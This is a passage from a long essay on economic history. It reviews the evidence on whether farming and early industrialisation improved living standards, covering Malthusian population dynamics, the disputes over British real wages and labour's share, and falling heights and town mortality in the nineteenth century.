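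This is the best direct evidence that taking up farming makes people work longer. However, the researchers compared different people at one time instead of following the same people as they took up farming. The Agta who farmed may already have differed from the rest, for instance by living where fish had become scarce. Unlike ancient foragers, who had no farmers to trade with, Agta foragers also trade part of their catch for rice, which may be one reason they can work so little.

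### Evidence that could settle the question

More bones and genomes from the same individuals would help most with stature. If individuals vary as much as they did in Marciniak's sample, researchers would need about 190 foragers and 190 farmers to have a good chance of detecting a real height difference of 2 cm. Marciniak's team had 23 foragers. Researchers would also need more DNA from outside Europe and better polygenic scores, because current scores predict ancient heights weakly. The most useful samples would come from places where foragers took up farming themselves, because the people who lived there before and after the change share most of their genes.

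Better evidence on children would matter even more. Excavators could compare the growth of children who died at a given age with the growth of survivors up to that same age, as recorded in the survivors' teeth. This would test how much selective mortality distorts the skeletal evidence. To turn ages at death into life expectancy, they would also need an independent estimate of how fast each population was growing.

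Even with perfect records, comparing farmers' skeletons with those of earlier foragers would not capture the losses of foragers whom farmers displaced. Where farmers moved in and took the land, as they did in much of Europe, some of the foragers who lived there died or left without ever becoming farmers. Any account of whether people alive at the time gained from farming should include their losses.

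## Why better technology before 1800 meant more people, not richer ones

Farming fed far more people than foraging could. Karnofsky cites an estimate of 4 million people worldwide in 10,000 BCE, and Persson (2008) gives about 250 million for Roman times in *The Malthus delusion*. A theory that goes back to a 1798 essay by Thomas Malthus predicts that better technology before 1800 led to more people and left each of them about as poor as before. If the theory is right, ten thousand years of population growth are not evidence for the aggregate claim, because the average person lived no better than a forager.

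### How population growth uses up a gain

This result follows if land is scarce, so that each additional worker adds less output than the one before, and if people have more surviving children when their incomes rise. *The Logic of the Malthusian Economy*, a draft chapter of Gregory Clark's book *A Farewell to Alms* (2007), illustrates the first condition with a fifty-acre farm. A farmer working alone does best by grazing sheep or cattle. With more workers, the farm can add milk cows, then grain, then a vegetable garden that people weed and manure. The land yields more at each step, but output per worker falls.

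Income per person in such an economy might follow the formula

y = A(T/L)^0.5

where A is the level of technique, T is the amount of land and L is the number of people. Suppose a valley has 100 people on 100 plots, each with an income of 10, and that births just balance deaths at this income. Then someone introduces a plough that raises A by 20%.

| | People | Income per person | Total output |
|---|---|---|---|
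| Before the plough | 100 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Just after | 100 | 12 | 1,200 |
| Some generations later | 121 | 10.9 | 1,320 |
| In the end | 144 | 10 | 1,440 |

At first everyone is 20% richer. Couples can afford to marry earlier and fewer children die, so the valley's population grows and each person has less land. Growth stops when income is back at 10, because births and deaths then balance again. By then the population has risen 44%, since L is under a square root and 1.2² = 1.44.

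Only births and deaths determine the income at which the valley settles, so the plough has no effect on it. If the villagers learn to keep their water clean, fewer of them die at any given income, so their numbers grow until they are poorer than before. Gregory Clark (2014), in *A world of woe*, accepts this reasoning and says that someone choosing a society before 1800 should have picked a violent one over an orderly one, because people there would have lived just as long on average and eaten better.

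People in such an economy needn't be starving. England's population was stable around 1400 and again around 1650, but a farm labourer's daily wage bought about eighteen pounds of wheat in 1400 and nine in 1650. Two pounds a day would have kept a labourer fit for work. Marriage customs help explain why incomes could settle well above the minimum. According to *The Malthusian Trap*, an online essay, women in parts of Europe typically married at 24 to 26 and between 10% and 25% never married, which kept births down. London wages stopped falling at about twice the level of wages in southern and eastern Europe.

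### Testing the theory across countries

Ashraf and Galor (2011), in *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch*, used how long ago people in each country took up farming as a proxy for their level of technology. Early farmers' descendants tended to have more advanced transport, metalwork and record-keeping. Comparing technology with population directly wouldn't show which caused which, because a large population may produce more inventions, but a dense population in 1500 can't have caused people to take up farming thousands of years earlier. Across 147 countries, those with 1% more years of farming had on average about 1.1% more people per square kilometre in 1500, after allowing for land quality, latitude, access to water and continent.

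Ashraf and Galor had income estimates for only 31 countries. Among these, countries with 1% more years of farming had, on average, 1.34% higher population density but only 0.16% higher income, and the income difference could easily be due to chance. At those rates, a country that had farmed twice as long would have had about two and a half times the density and perhaps 12% more income.

This fits Malthus's theory, but the estimate for income is too imprecise to rule out a gain. A rough calculation from the published margin of error puts the effect on income of doubling the years of farming between a small loss and a gain of about a third. When Ashraf and Galor gave populous countries more weight, their estimate rose from 0.16% to 0.28% but remained statistically insignificant.

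The population figures are also weak. Most come from a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. Guinnane (2021) argues in *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World* that the atlas's figures before 1500 are mostly guesses. For example, the atlas gives Afghanistan half of Iran's population in every year before 1900. McEvedy and Jones also tended to estimate a place's population from the kind of economy they thought it had. If they gave technically advanced societies larger populations for this reason, part of the link Ashraf and Galor found comes from the atlas's assumptions.

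Ashraf and Galor added to the problem by splitting the atlas's larger regions into modern countries and giving every country in a region the same density. When Guinnane left these countries out, the link between early farming and population density remained statistically significant, but its size changed greatly. Early farming probably led to denser populations, but the exact percentages are not very reliable.

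### How strong was the trap?

Clark makes the boldest claim, that the average person in 1800 was no better off than the average person 100,000 years earlier. He points out that population grew so slowly before 1800 that women must have averaged only about 2.005 children who survived to adulthood. He also reports that people in England in 1800 ate an average of about 2,300 calories a day, roughly the same as modern foragers, and that English farm workers produced about half as many calories per hour of work as those foragers.

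Such slow growth means something held population down, but it could have been disease or war rather than low income. Persson objects that Clark's own English data show no significant effect of income on births, and that deaths, if anything, rose with income. He also cites estimates that Roman incomes were at least twice subsistence level and that English incomes in 1688 were about three and a half times that level.

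Clark uses "subsistence" for whatever income balances births and deaths, so high incomes alone don't refute him. A lasting rise in income would be harder for him to explain, and Persson infers one from the growth of European towns. When a larger share of people live in towns, each farmer has to feed more people. In Persson's example, the share rises from 5% to 20%, and output per farm worker has to double or triple, depending on how much food the country imports.

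The most detailed evidence comes from England. *When Did Growth Begin?* (Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2021) uses wages and population from 1250 to 1870 to estimate both parts of the mechanism. The effect of scarce land was strong, with an exponent on land of about one-half, as in the valley. Plagues helped to halve the population between 1300 and 1450, and wages rose steeply. Wages fell as the population recovered, and by 1630 both were almost exactly back at their 1300 levels.

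Population responded much more weakly to income. Doubling incomes raised population growth by only 3 to 6 percentage points a decade. After a plague, wages would have taken 116 to 354 years to fall halfway back to their old level. The shorter estimate allows for changes in how many days a year people worked, while the longer one assumes this number stayed constant.

When population responds this weakly to income, steady improvement in technique can keep incomes up. If technique improves by 3% a decade, population has to grow by about 6% a decade to cancel the gain. On the higher estimate, population grows that fast only once income has doubled, so income settles at twice its old level for as long as the improvements continue. Persson had argued in theory that this was possible, and Bouscasse and colleagues think it could explain long periods of prosperity such as those of ancient Rome and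 Song China. But they found no productivity growth in England between 1250 and 1600, so only plague kept wages up there in those centuries.

Estimates for other countries vary more. *Speed of Convergence in a Malthusian World* (Deseau, 2023) studied many economies between the eleventh and eighteenth centuries and found that they typically took around 120 years to return halfway to their old level, though Spain took less than 50. *Malthus Was Right* (Madsen, Robertson and Ye, 2019) found a strong Malthusian trap in up to 17 countries, with adjustment times that Deseau puts at one to three decades. Madsen, Robertson and Ye acknowledge in their VoxEU article *Taking Malthus seriously* that earlier research consistently found population responses too small to stop wages from growing.

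The fastest of these estimates is hard to believe. The valley would lose half its gain in ten years only if its population grew by about 20% in that time. Even in the boom between 1740 and 1860, England's population grew by only about 10% a decade.

If the slower estimates are right and population took a century or more to catch up, the people who first used a better plough gained from it, and so did their children and grandchildren. Later generations were more numerous but lost the extra income. This is the opposite of transition harm, in which the first generations suffer and later ones benefit.

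### What is known about living standards before 1700

On the standard income figures that Karnofsky uses, the average person's income grew by less than 15% in all of history up to 500 BCE and was no higher 1,500 years later. It then rose by about 20% between 1000 and 1300 and another 20% by 1700. He also found papers arguing that historians can say little more about life expectancy in ancient Rome than that it was between 20 and 30 years.

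The income figures look more exact than they are. Angus Maddison, who compiled the best-known series, put western Europe's income per person at $450 in the year 1 and $1,232 in 1820, in 1990 dollars. Persson reports one estimate of about $1,700 for the Roman Empire. The two areas aren't identical, but Europeans' incomes nearly tripled over eighteen centuries if we start from Maddison's figure and fell if we start from the Roman one.

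There is even less evidence about other parts of life. Karnofsky's summary of the period covers 16 aspects of life and lists eight as "unknown", including mental health, the treatment of children and how people spent their time. The evidence fits both Clark's view that nothing improved for the average person and a slow rise in income of up to two-thirds over about twelve thousand years.

### Was farming worth it?

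Even if farming made the average person worse off, whether through poorer health or through hierarchy and slavery, whether it was good overall depends on how to count the additional people. Suppose a forager's life has a value of 10 and a Roman-era farmer's life a value of 5, where 0 is a life only just worth living. Average welfare then halved, but total welfare rose from 40 million to 1,250 million because there were about sixty times as many people. On these population figures, the total would have fallen only if a farmer's life had less than about a sixtieth of the value of a forager's.

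If farmers' lives were worse than nothing, say –1 on average, the total would be –250 million, and farming would have been a disaster by either measure. Someone who adds up welfare therefore has to know whether a typical peasant or slave had a life worth living, which evidence from wages and skeletons can't establish.

The main objection to judging outcomes by total welfare is that a large enough population whose lives are barely worth living would count as better than a smaller one whose lives are excellent. The philosopher Derek Parfit called this the repugnant conclusion.

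Averages avoid that problem, but they can rise when things get worse. If everyone alive were in agony, adding people in slightly milder agony would raise the average, even though it would only add suffering. An average can also rise because people have died. English real wages rose by 161% between 1270 and 1440, largely because plague had left fewer workers to share the land.

How much of history supports optimism about technology depends on whether we judge by total or average wellbeing. Someone who judges by the total, and thinks most past lives were worth living, can count the whole period since farming began as a success, while someone who judges by the average can count only the last few centuries.

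### What ended the pattern, and could it return?

Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that English productivity began to grow around 1600, at about 2% a decade, and that its growth rate rose to 5% a decade after 1810. Production also came to depend less on land because coal-fired steam engines supplied energy that people had previously got from fields and forests. The exponent on land fell from 0.54 before industrialisation to 0.29 by 1860. If the exponent in the valley were 0.25, its population would have to more than double, rather than grow by 44%, to cancel the gain from a 20% improvement.

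Bouscasse and colleagues calculate that if land had mattered as little as it did in 1860, productivity growth of 6% a decade would eventually have made wages 19 times as high as with no growth, even if people had kept having more children when their incomes rose.

Emigration helped too. Blanc and Wacziarg (2025) argue in *Malthusian Migrations* that moving to the Americas relieved population pressure in Europe and so brought modern growth sooner. The migrants gained more land (T in the formula), much of which other people had been living on.

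From the late nineteenth century, higher incomes went with fewer births instead of more. Bouscasse and colleagues suggest that parents chose to spend more on each child as education became more valuable, and that women gained more say within marriage.

Either change could be reversed. If innovation stopped and higher incomes again led to more births, wages would drift back down, though probably over centuries. Low birth rates would prevent this, but they may not last. A group that started as 1% of the population and doubled every generation, whatever its income, would be a majority after seven generations, or roughly two hundred years, if everyone else's numbers stayed constant. This would happen only if nearly all the children kept their parents' customs, which is far from certain. A return of the Malthusian mechanism therefore seems possible in the long run, but it gives little reason to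 expect population growth to cancel the gains from new technology within the next few generations.

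## Wages in the British Industrial Revolution

Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that English productivity had been growing for nearly two centuries by the 1780s. Historians have long disagreed about how much of the gain reached workers over the next sixty years, and Acemoglu and Johnson's account of early industry depends on the answer. Estimates of the rise in real wages between 1780 and 1840 range from 12% to 46.5%. Much of the disagreement is about how to use old account books to measure what people could buy.

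### From an account book to a living standard

To work out a labourer's yearly income from daily wages, historians have to multiply the day's pay by the number of days worked. Few records give that number, so many studies assume 250 days a year in every century. *Unreal wages?* (Humphries and Weisdorf, 2018) cites evidence of working years as short as 165 days in the Middle Ages and as long as 330 during industrialisation. Suppose an estate paid its labourers 12 pence a day in 1780 and 18 pence in 1840. If they worked 250 days in both years, their yearly pay rose by 50%, but if they worked 250 days in 1780 and 300 in 1840, it rose by 80%.

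The historian then divides the labourers' income by the price of a basket of goods. Suppose bread doubled in price while cloth halved. The cost of living rose by 70% for a family that spent four-fifths of its money on bread and the rest on cloth, but by only 40% for one that spent three-fifths on bread. Historians who agree about the daily wage could therefore find that the labourers' real income fell by 12% or rose by 29%, depending on the days worked and the basket they assume.

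Horrell (2023), in *Household consumption patterns and the consumer price index, England, 1260-1869*, found that households in the industrial period spent more on imported groceries and manufactured goods, which let them switch to whatever had become cheaper. A fixed basket does not reflect such switching, so Horrell updated the basket at intervals and linked the results. According to LSE's 2024 summary of the article, the new index stays close to those of Allen and Clark until the later eighteenth century and then diverges from them. Prices are therefore least certain in the decades under dispute.

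### Four estimates for the same sixty years

Feinstein (1998), in *Pessimism Perpetuated*, compiled new series of earnings and prices for manual workers. He then adjusted for unemployment, the number of dependants each worker supported and the costs of living in towns. He concluded that the average working-class family's standard of living rose by less than 15% between the 1780s and the 1850s.

Clark was much more optimistic, mainly because he used a different price index. *Pessimism preserved* (Allen 2007) combined what seemed best in each man's price data and arrived at an index much closer to Feinstein's.

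Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth during the Industrial Revolution*, which a journal published in 2022, sets the estimates side by side.

| Growth from 1780 to 1840 | Rise |
|---|---|
| Real wages, Feinstein | 12% |
| Real wages, Feinstein's pay with Allen's prices | 18% |
| Real wages, Humphries and Weisdorf | 35% |
| Real wages, Clark (2010) | 46.5% |
| Output per worker, as Allen gave it in 2009 | 46% |
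| Output per worker, newer data | 38% |

The highest and lowest estimates of wage growth differ by less than half a percentage point a year. With Clark's estimate and the newer data, wages grew faster than output per worker, so they did not lag behind it.

Humphries and Weisdorf avoided guessing how many days men worked each year by collecting 6,800 payments to men hired by the year. These men usually got food and lodging as well as cash, so their total income had to be estimated. Humphries and Weisdorf valued the food and lodging at the price of a standard basket, then divided total income by the price of the same basket. Food and lodging therefore count as exactly one basket in every year, regardless of their quality, and all the growth in the series comes from the cash.

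They also assume that day labourers earned about as much in a year as men on annual contracts, since otherwise workers would have switched from one to the other. This assumption matters a great deal because by 1871 only about 16% of hired farm workers were on annual contracts. When they tested somewhat higher earnings for day labourers, the long-run trend hardly changed.

The series differ on both when and how much wages stalled. In Allen's figures, real wages grew by 0.39% a year from 1760 to 1800 and then not at all until 1830. Clark's series for unskilled building workers, which Bouscasse and colleagues use, falls slightly between 1730 and 1800 and rises sharply afterwards. Gallardo Albarrán's figures follow a similar pattern. If Clark's timing is right, wages stagnated when there were few factories and rose as factories spread, which makes machinery a much less likely cause of the stagnation.

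### Engels' pause

*Engels' pause* (Allen 2009) named the decades of slow wage growth after Friedrich Engels, who wrote in 1845 that industrialists were growing rich on the misery of their workers. Allen compared the 46% rise in output per worker between 1780 and 1840 with Feinstein's estimate that wages rose by 12%. Over the next sixty years, output per worker rose by 90% and real wages by 123%. Allen also estimated that labour's share of national income fell from about 60% in the late eighteenth century to around half by the mid-nineteenth, while the profit share rose from about 20% to over 40%.

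In his explanation, the new techniques needed a lot of capital, including machines and the houses and streets of growing towns. Firms could not easily replace capital with workers. He puts the elasticity of substitution at about 0.2, which means that if labour became 10% more expensive relative to capital, firms would use only about 2% more capital per worker. Capital was therefore scarce, and its owners could earn high returns.

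Those returns eventually paid for more capital. Household budgets suggest that workers on average saved nothing, whereas Allen estimates that capitalists saved 19.6% of their profits and landowners 13.8% of their rents. At those rates, a country saves 6.7% of its national income if profits and rents each make up 20% of it, and 9.2% if profits rise to 40% and rents fall to 10%. By about 1850 the stock of capital had caught up with what the new techniques required, and wages began to rise along with output.

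If Allen is right, there was a long pause in wage growth, but that isn't strong evidence for Acemoglu and Johnson's view of why the pause ended. In Allen's model, wages recover because owners invest their profits, and wages would have recovered even without unions or a wider vote.

Allen's model reproduces the timing of the pause well, but it can't show that labour's share fell, because he assumed the fall. To fit the model, he set labour's share at 68% in 1770 and 58% in 1860, so the model produced only the path between those years.

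Allen also sets aside an older explanation, that the pause was due to bad luck. War with France and poor harvests made food expensive, and the Corn Laws, which restricted grain imports, kept it expensive until 1846. Allen thinks these events were incidental because his model fits the data without them. That conclusion seems too quick, since a model with enough adjustable parameters can fit a short data series while leaving out a real cause. Any part of the pause that came from war or the Corn Laws was not a harm caused by industrial technology.

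### What workers bought and what they made

Crafts accepts Feinstein's pay data and Allen's prices but disputes what Allen inferred from them. He first calculates that Allen's own method should have given a 39% rise in output per worker, not 46%, and that better data published since then give 38%.

His main objection is that Allen used the wrong kind of real wage to calculate labour's share. Suppose a weaver earns 10 shillings a week when a yard of cloth and a loaf of bread each cost a shilling. The price of cloth then halves, while the wage and the price of bread stay the same. The weaver can still buy 10 loaves, but the employer now has to sell 20 yards of cloth instead of 10 to pay the wage. The product wage, which is pay divided by the price of what workers produce, has therefore doubled, while the consumption wage, which is pay divided by the price of what they buy, hasn't changed.

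Something like this happened in Britain. Cotton goods became much cheaper, but workers spent most of their money on other things and foreigners bought much of the cloth. An index of Britain's export prices relative to its import prices fell from 196 in 1801 to 109 in 1840.

To find labour's share of national income, one needs the product wage:

S = wL / pY = (w/p) / (Y/L)

where w is the money wage, L the number of workers, p the price level of everything the country produces and Y its real output. The share rises if the product wage, w/p, grows faster than output per worker, Y/L, and falls if it grows more slowly.

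In the 1820s, for example, the product wage rose by 10.8% and output per worker by 7.6%. Labour's share began the decade at 59%, so it ended at 59 × 1.108 / 1.076, or about 61%. The consumption wage rose by only 2.4%, and anyone who used it in the formula instead would conclude that labour's share had fallen to about 56%.

| Share of national income | 1770 | 1800 | 1820 | 1840 | 1860 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
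| Labour, Allen | 56.5% | 55.8% | 48.3% | 49.0% | 44.4% |
| Labour, Crafts | 61.0% | 55.8% | 59.0% | 59.2% | 60.2% |
| Land, Crafts | 21.8% | 18.3% | 15.8% | 12.5% | 8.5% |
| Profits, Crafts | 17.2% | 25.9% | 25.2% | 28.3% | 31.3% |

In Crafts's figures, labour's share of income dipped in the late eighteenth century and then recovered. The share going to profits was much larger by 1860, but almost all of the increase came out of landlords' share.

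The choice of wage accounts for most of the disagreement about the labour share in 1840. Putting the consumption wage into Crafts's formula gives a share of about 51%, close to Allen's 49%. The choice of wage explains much less of the disagreement about 1860.

Allen had foreseen part of this objection. He repeated his calculation with money wages and national income in current prices, which avoids the choice between the two real wages, and still found that labour's share fell from 50% in 1801 to 45% in 1841. But he used older estimates of national income, while Crafts had newer, annual ones. Allen later used social tables (contemporaries' lists of how many families belonged to each class and what they earned) to put labour's share at 56.6% in both 1798 and 1846, which also counts against his earlier result. Humphries and Weisdorf find a milder pause, in which labour's share dropped below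 60% during early industrialisation and then recovered to about 65%.

The evidence now seems to favour Crafts on labour's share. That counts against the theory that employers kept a large gain that workers could have had, but it doesn't mean that workers did well. The consumption wage is the better guide to whether people benefited from the new technology, and Crafts estimates that it rose by only 27% between 1770 and 1840, while output per worker rose by 44%.

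### Slow machines and fast-growing families

Crafts puts more weight on the fact that there were few gains to share, which Smith also stresses. He estimates that productivity, after allowing for growth in labour, capital and land, rose by only 0.3% to 0.5% a year before 1830. Textiles, metals and machine-making together employed 13.4% of workers even in 1851. Steam power added about 0.02 percentage points to the yearly growth of output per worker between 1800 and 1830. Its contribution peaked at 0.41 points between 1850 and 1870, almost a century after James Watt's patent.

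He therefore calls the period a poor precedent for fears that AI, as a powerful general technology, will quickly raise output while cutting labour's share of it. In his view, neither happened in industrial Britain. His argument removes one reason for alarm but offers little reassurance, because machines spread slowly in that economy and we can't infer from it what would happen if they spread fast.

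Crafts reports that population growth also tripled, from about 0.36% a year before 1770 to 1.13% over the next fifty years. Earlier experience suggested that the economy could support growth of just under 0.5% a year without a fall in wages. By 1820 the country had about 35% more people than that rate would have produced. In earlier centuries, such an excess would have cut real wages by about a quarter. Instead they rose by 12%, so new technology may have helped workers much more than the rise in wages alone would indicate.

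In the 2025 version of their paper, Bouscasse and colleagues attribute stagnant wages mainly to population growth, which meant more people had to share the same land. They estimate that productivity grew by 2% a decade before 1800. That could offset population growth of at most about 4% a decade, but after 1770 the population grew at about three times that rate.

Allen's model supports them up to a point. When he ran it without population growth, wages kept up with output and the pause disappeared. But in his model population growth holds wages down because each new worker needs tools and a house, whereas in theirs the main constraint is land. To explain why wages rose after 1860 although the population was still growing fast, Allen says that capital had caught up, while they say that coal had made land less important.

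The model behind the population explanation can't be used to test whether employers became better at holding pay down after 1760, which matters for the dispute about power. Bouscasse and colleagues assume that competition makes employers pay workers the value of what they add. They point out that their results wouldn't change if employers always underpaid by the same proportion. But if underpayment grew, it would appear in the model as slower productivity growth. The model is also a poor guide to income shares. Taken at face value, its exponents would give workers 23% of national income in 1760 and 36% in 1860, far below any estimate in the table.

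### Who is missing from the average

Most wage series record men's pay. Humphries and Weisdorf calculate that before the nineteenth century an unskilled man's income could not keep a wife and three children at what Allen calls a "respectable" standard, so most families needed other earnings. Many women earned money by spinning at home until machines took over the work. If a husband's pay rises from 10 shillings a week to 11 while his wife loses the 3 shillings she made from spinning, his wage rises 10% but the family's income falls 15%. Including children's earnings can also mislead, because a family that sends an eight-year-old to work in a mill has more money but is not obviously better off.

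Longer hours raise a similar doubt about yearly incomes. Humphries and Weisdorf compared the annual contracts with day wages to infer how many days a labourer must have worked to earn the same amount. The number rose from under 150 days in the later Middle Ages to well over 300 during industrialisation. They can't tell whether people chose to work more so that they could buy sugar and cotton, or had to because they had lost other ways of living. Most of the extra income is a real gain if people chose the work, but much of it only compensates for lost rest if they had no choice.

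Average wages also hide the heavy losses of some workers, such as the handloom weavers. Crafts cites counts of 240,000 handloom weavers in 1820 and 43,000 in 1850. Their weekly pay rose from 75 pence in 1770 to 276 in 1805, then fell back to 75 by 1830. If one worker in 25 loses two-thirds of their pay while everyone else gains 10%, average pay still rises by about 7%.

Threshing machines also took winter work away from farm labourers, who had threshed grain by hand. In the "Captain Swing" riots of 1830 to 1832, labourers protested against the machines and destroyed many of them.

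Other families moved up into the lower middle class, which grew from 8.6% of families in 1798 to 15.4% in 1846, according to social tables that Crafts cites. This growth fits Acemoglu and Johnson's claim that new tasks can make up for automation, but it suggests that the new tasks arrived earlier than they say. Clerical jobs did little to help a fifty-year-old weaver who couldn't become a clerk. Wages also don't measure the effects of crowded and dirty towns, so historians use heights and death rates to study those.

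### What would settle the dispute

Records of what ordinary families bought and what they paid in rent would narrow the disagreement between Clark and his critics more than further wage data. These records would need to cover many towns and be frequent enough to show changes in spending. To measure days worked, historians would need payrolls that cover the same labourers for whole years, including the weeks when nobody hired them.

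Profits are the weakest part of the argument about income shares. Allen and Crafts both calculate them by subtracting wages and rents from national income, so any error in those figures ends up in profits. Business accounts offer a direct check. Allen cites returns of 9% to 13% in cotton around 1800 and 12% to 16% in wool in the 1850s. A sample that covered more trades and included failed firms could show whether profits really doubled.

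None of this would show what wages would have been without the machines. To estimate that, historians have to compare places where machines arrived early with similar places where they arrived late, and account for migration between them. Historians can use such comparisons to identify who lost work to a particular machine, but the method is less suited to measuring benefits that reached the whole country, such as cheaper cloth. It therefore can't fully establish whether workers as a whole would have been better off without industrialisation.

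## Height and death rates in the first industrial societies

In the United States and Britain, average height and life expectancy seem to have fallen for a time during industrialisation, even though incomes were rising.

### Shorter soldiers in a richer country

Average income in the United States grew by 60% between 1820 and 1860, yet army records suggest that men born from the 1830s onwards were shorter as adults than those born just before them. Historians call this the antebellum puzzle because it concerns the decades before the Civil War. Researchers have reported similar falls in height for Britain, Sweden and the Habsburg monarchy.

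John Komlos, an economic historian who has worked on the puzzle since the 1980s, thinks the main cause was food. *Clarifications of a Puzzle* (Komlos and A'Hearn, 2019) reports that the price of farm goods rose by 120% relative to other goods in the decades before the war. Wages came to buy about 13% less farm produce than in the late 1820s. The share of workers in farming had fallen from 71% to 56%, and farming methods were improving only slowly. Families responded by eating less, especially less protein, and buying more manufactured goods. By one estimate, food intake fell by 9% to 14%. Inequality was also growing, so the rich could keep eating well while poorer families cut back.

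On this account the damage lasted about a generation. Mechanical reapers, better ploughs and higher milk yields then made food more plentiful, and heights stopped falling by the 1860s.

### Who joins an army

Bodenhorn, Guinnane and Mroz (2017), in *Sample-Selection Biases and the Industrialization Puzzle*, doubt that Americans or Britons became shorter. Most of the evidence comes from volunteer soldiers, and men decide whether to volunteer partly by comparing army pay with what they could earn elsewhere. Taller men tend to earn more as civilians, partly because a healthy childhood makes people both taller and more productive. Tall men may therefore stop enlisting when the economy grows.

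Suppose a county has 1,000 young men. Half are 70 inches tall and half are 66, so the true average is 68.

| | Tall recruits | Short recruits | Recruits' average height |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian pay is poor | 100 | 100 | 68 inches |
| Civilian pay is good | 25 | 75 | 67 inches |
| Civilian pay is good and every man is half an inch taller | 25 | 75 | 67.5 inches |

The recorded average falls by an inch in the second row, although nobody is shorter, and by half an inch in the third, although everybody is taller.

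Historians often correct a sample that contains too many labourers by giving each labourer less weight. This works only if the labourers who enlist are typical of labourers. If all 1,000 men in the county were labourers, reweighting would change nothing. Bias distorts the trend in height only if it changes over time, since recruits who are always an inch shorter than other men still show the right trend.

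Armies in countries with conscription measured nearly all young men, including those who never served, so their records can be compared with those of volunteers. Bodenhorn and his colleagues collected 169 samples from 101 studies and looked for falls in height of at least 1 cm within a decade. Such falls appeared in 20% of the conscript samples, more than half of the volunteer samples and 70% of the prisoner samples. After they allowed for region, period and sample size, volunteer samples were still about 45 percentage points more likely than conscript samples to show a fall.

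This is good evidence that selection produces some of the recorded falls, but it doesn't show which ones. Conscripts and volunteers mostly came from different countries, and heights may really have fallen in only some of them. Bodenhorn and colleagues averaged 21 North American samples, weighted by size, and found a fall of only about 0.2 cm between 1830 and 1890. Komlos and A'Hearn object that ten of these samples cover people whose heights they would not expect to fall, such as the rich, and that the period includes decades when diets were improving.

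### The Union Army

The northern army in the Civil War allows a more direct test. Grown men's heights don't change, so men born in the same year should have the same average height whether they enlist at 24 or 27. Bodenhorn and his co-authors found that those who joined later in the war were half an inch to nearly an inch shorter, so the army was evidently taking different kinds of men as the war went on.

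Komlos and A'Hearn accept this, and note that a writer had noticed it in 1869. They therefore compare only men who enlisted within the same 90-day period, since the job market can't have changed much in that time. In each of three such periods, the youngest recruits were 0.4 to 0.8 inches shorter than those born in 1831. They add that army pay, including enlistment bonuses, rose from 64% of urban civilian wages to 103% during the war. If pay had determined who joined, later recruits should have been taller. They think patriotism brought in men of every class at first and then faded.

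The argument about pay helps Komlos and A'Hearn less than it seems to, since it also means that something other than pay was changing who enlisted. The 90-day comparison is more convincing, but men born earlier were also older when they enlisted, and a man of 33 who leaves a farm and a family to fight may be less typical of his age group than a man of 20. To check this, Komlos and A'Hearn compared soldiers' wealth with that of northern men the same age. Soldiers aged 23 had about 60% as much, but soldiers aged 30 had only 45%. If poorer men were shorter, the older recruits were shorter relative to their age group than the younger ones were, so the true fall in height was larger than the measured one. Bodenhorn, Guinnane and Mroz answered in *Diagnosing Sample-Selection Bias in Historical Heights* (2019) that nobody can estimate average heights properly without knowing how men came to be in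 the sample.

Zimran (2018), in *Sample-Selection Bias and Height Trends in the Nineteenth-Century United States*, tried to model which men enlisted. Zimran traced soldiers to their childhood homes in the census, compared them with a random sample of boys, and used each county's vote for Abraham Lincoln in 1860 to estimate differences that the census doesn't record. Men from counties that supported Lincoln were more likely to enlist, but a county's politics should not affect how tall its children grow. Suppose two counties have similar families, but few men enlist in the one that opposed Lincoln. If those few are shorter than the other county's recruits, the army probably attracts less healthy men where enlistment is rare. The size of the gap indicates how large a correction to make.

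This correction reduces the estimated fall in average height between men born in 1832 and those born in 1860 from 1.29 inches to 0.64 inches. Much of the difference arose because historians had combined height records from two very different armies. The Union Army enrolled nearly half of all eligible men at some point, whereas the peacetime army that measured those born after 1846 took about 2%, many of whom had few other prospects.

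The fall in American heights was probably real but only about half as large as historians had thought. A rough calculation from Zimran's published test gives a range from almost nothing to an inch and a quarter. The estimate for men born between 1832 and 1846, a fall of 0.94 inches, is more secure. The British evidence is weaker. Bodenhorn and his co-authors found signs of selection bias in both British army samples they tested, and Zimran warns that the bias may be worse where there was no mass enlistment like that of the Civil War.

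### Was there a crisis in the factory towns?

Death records do not depend on who volunteers, as some height records do. The historians Simon Szreter and Graham Mooney argued in 1998 that mortality worsened in Britain's fast-growing industrial towns, and they repeat the argument in *Scarlet Fever and nineteenth-century mortality trends. A Reply to Romola Davenport* (2020). They estimate that average life expectancy in towns of more than 100,000 people was 29 or 30 years in the 1830s and 1840s. Szreter blamed local politics, arguing that ratepayers who wanted low taxes would not pay for better housing, vaccination and public works.

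Davenport (2020), in *Urbanization and mortality in Britain, c. 1800–50*, points out that those figures rested on little evidence. The estimate for the 1830s came from Glasgow alone, and the one for the 1840s from Liverpool and Manchester. The Liverpool figure used deaths in a single year. The Manchester figure covered only the most urban parts of the district, while later figures covered the whole district, including outskirts with much lower death rates. Davenport recalculated life expectancy for 1838–44 using the same districts as in later decades.

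| Life expectancy at birth | 1838–44 | 1851–60 | 1861–70 | 1891–1900 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liverpool | 27 | 27 | 25 | 30 |
| Manchester | 28 | 30 | 29 | 36 |
| Sheffield | 35 | 34 | 33 | 39 |
| Birmingham | 36 | 35 | 35 | 38 |
| Average of seven large towns | 33 | 33 | 33 | 39 |

These figures are terrible, but they don't show a crisis that ended in the 1850s. However, they leave out 1845–50, when refugees from the Irish famine arrived in Liverpool desperately ill and cholera struck several towns. They also begin too late to show whether town life had become more dangerous in the early 1830s, and no comparable data exist for large English towns before 1838.

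For the earlier change, Davenport studied eight smaller places, from farming parishes to industrial villages. On a simple average of the published rates, deaths between the ages of one and four rose from 76 per 1,000 children in 1825–37 to 96 in 1838–44. Deaths in the first year of life rose much less, from 118 to 132 per 1,000 births. The comparison isn't exact because the later figures cover larger districts around each parish, but most districts were about as densely populated as the parishes. One of the sharpest rises was in and around Morchard Bishop, an isolated farming parish in Devon. Young children also died at higher rates in Paris, Marseilles and Stockholm, which was barely growing. A failure of government in English factory towns can't explain those deaths.

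Davenport thinks scarlet fever explains many of them. The streptococcus bacteria that cause it vary greatly in how deadly they are. Before 1830, British doctors treated many cases and saw few deaths. Then epidemics began killing large numbers of children in Britain, the United States and Scandinavia. The disease became mild again after about 1870.

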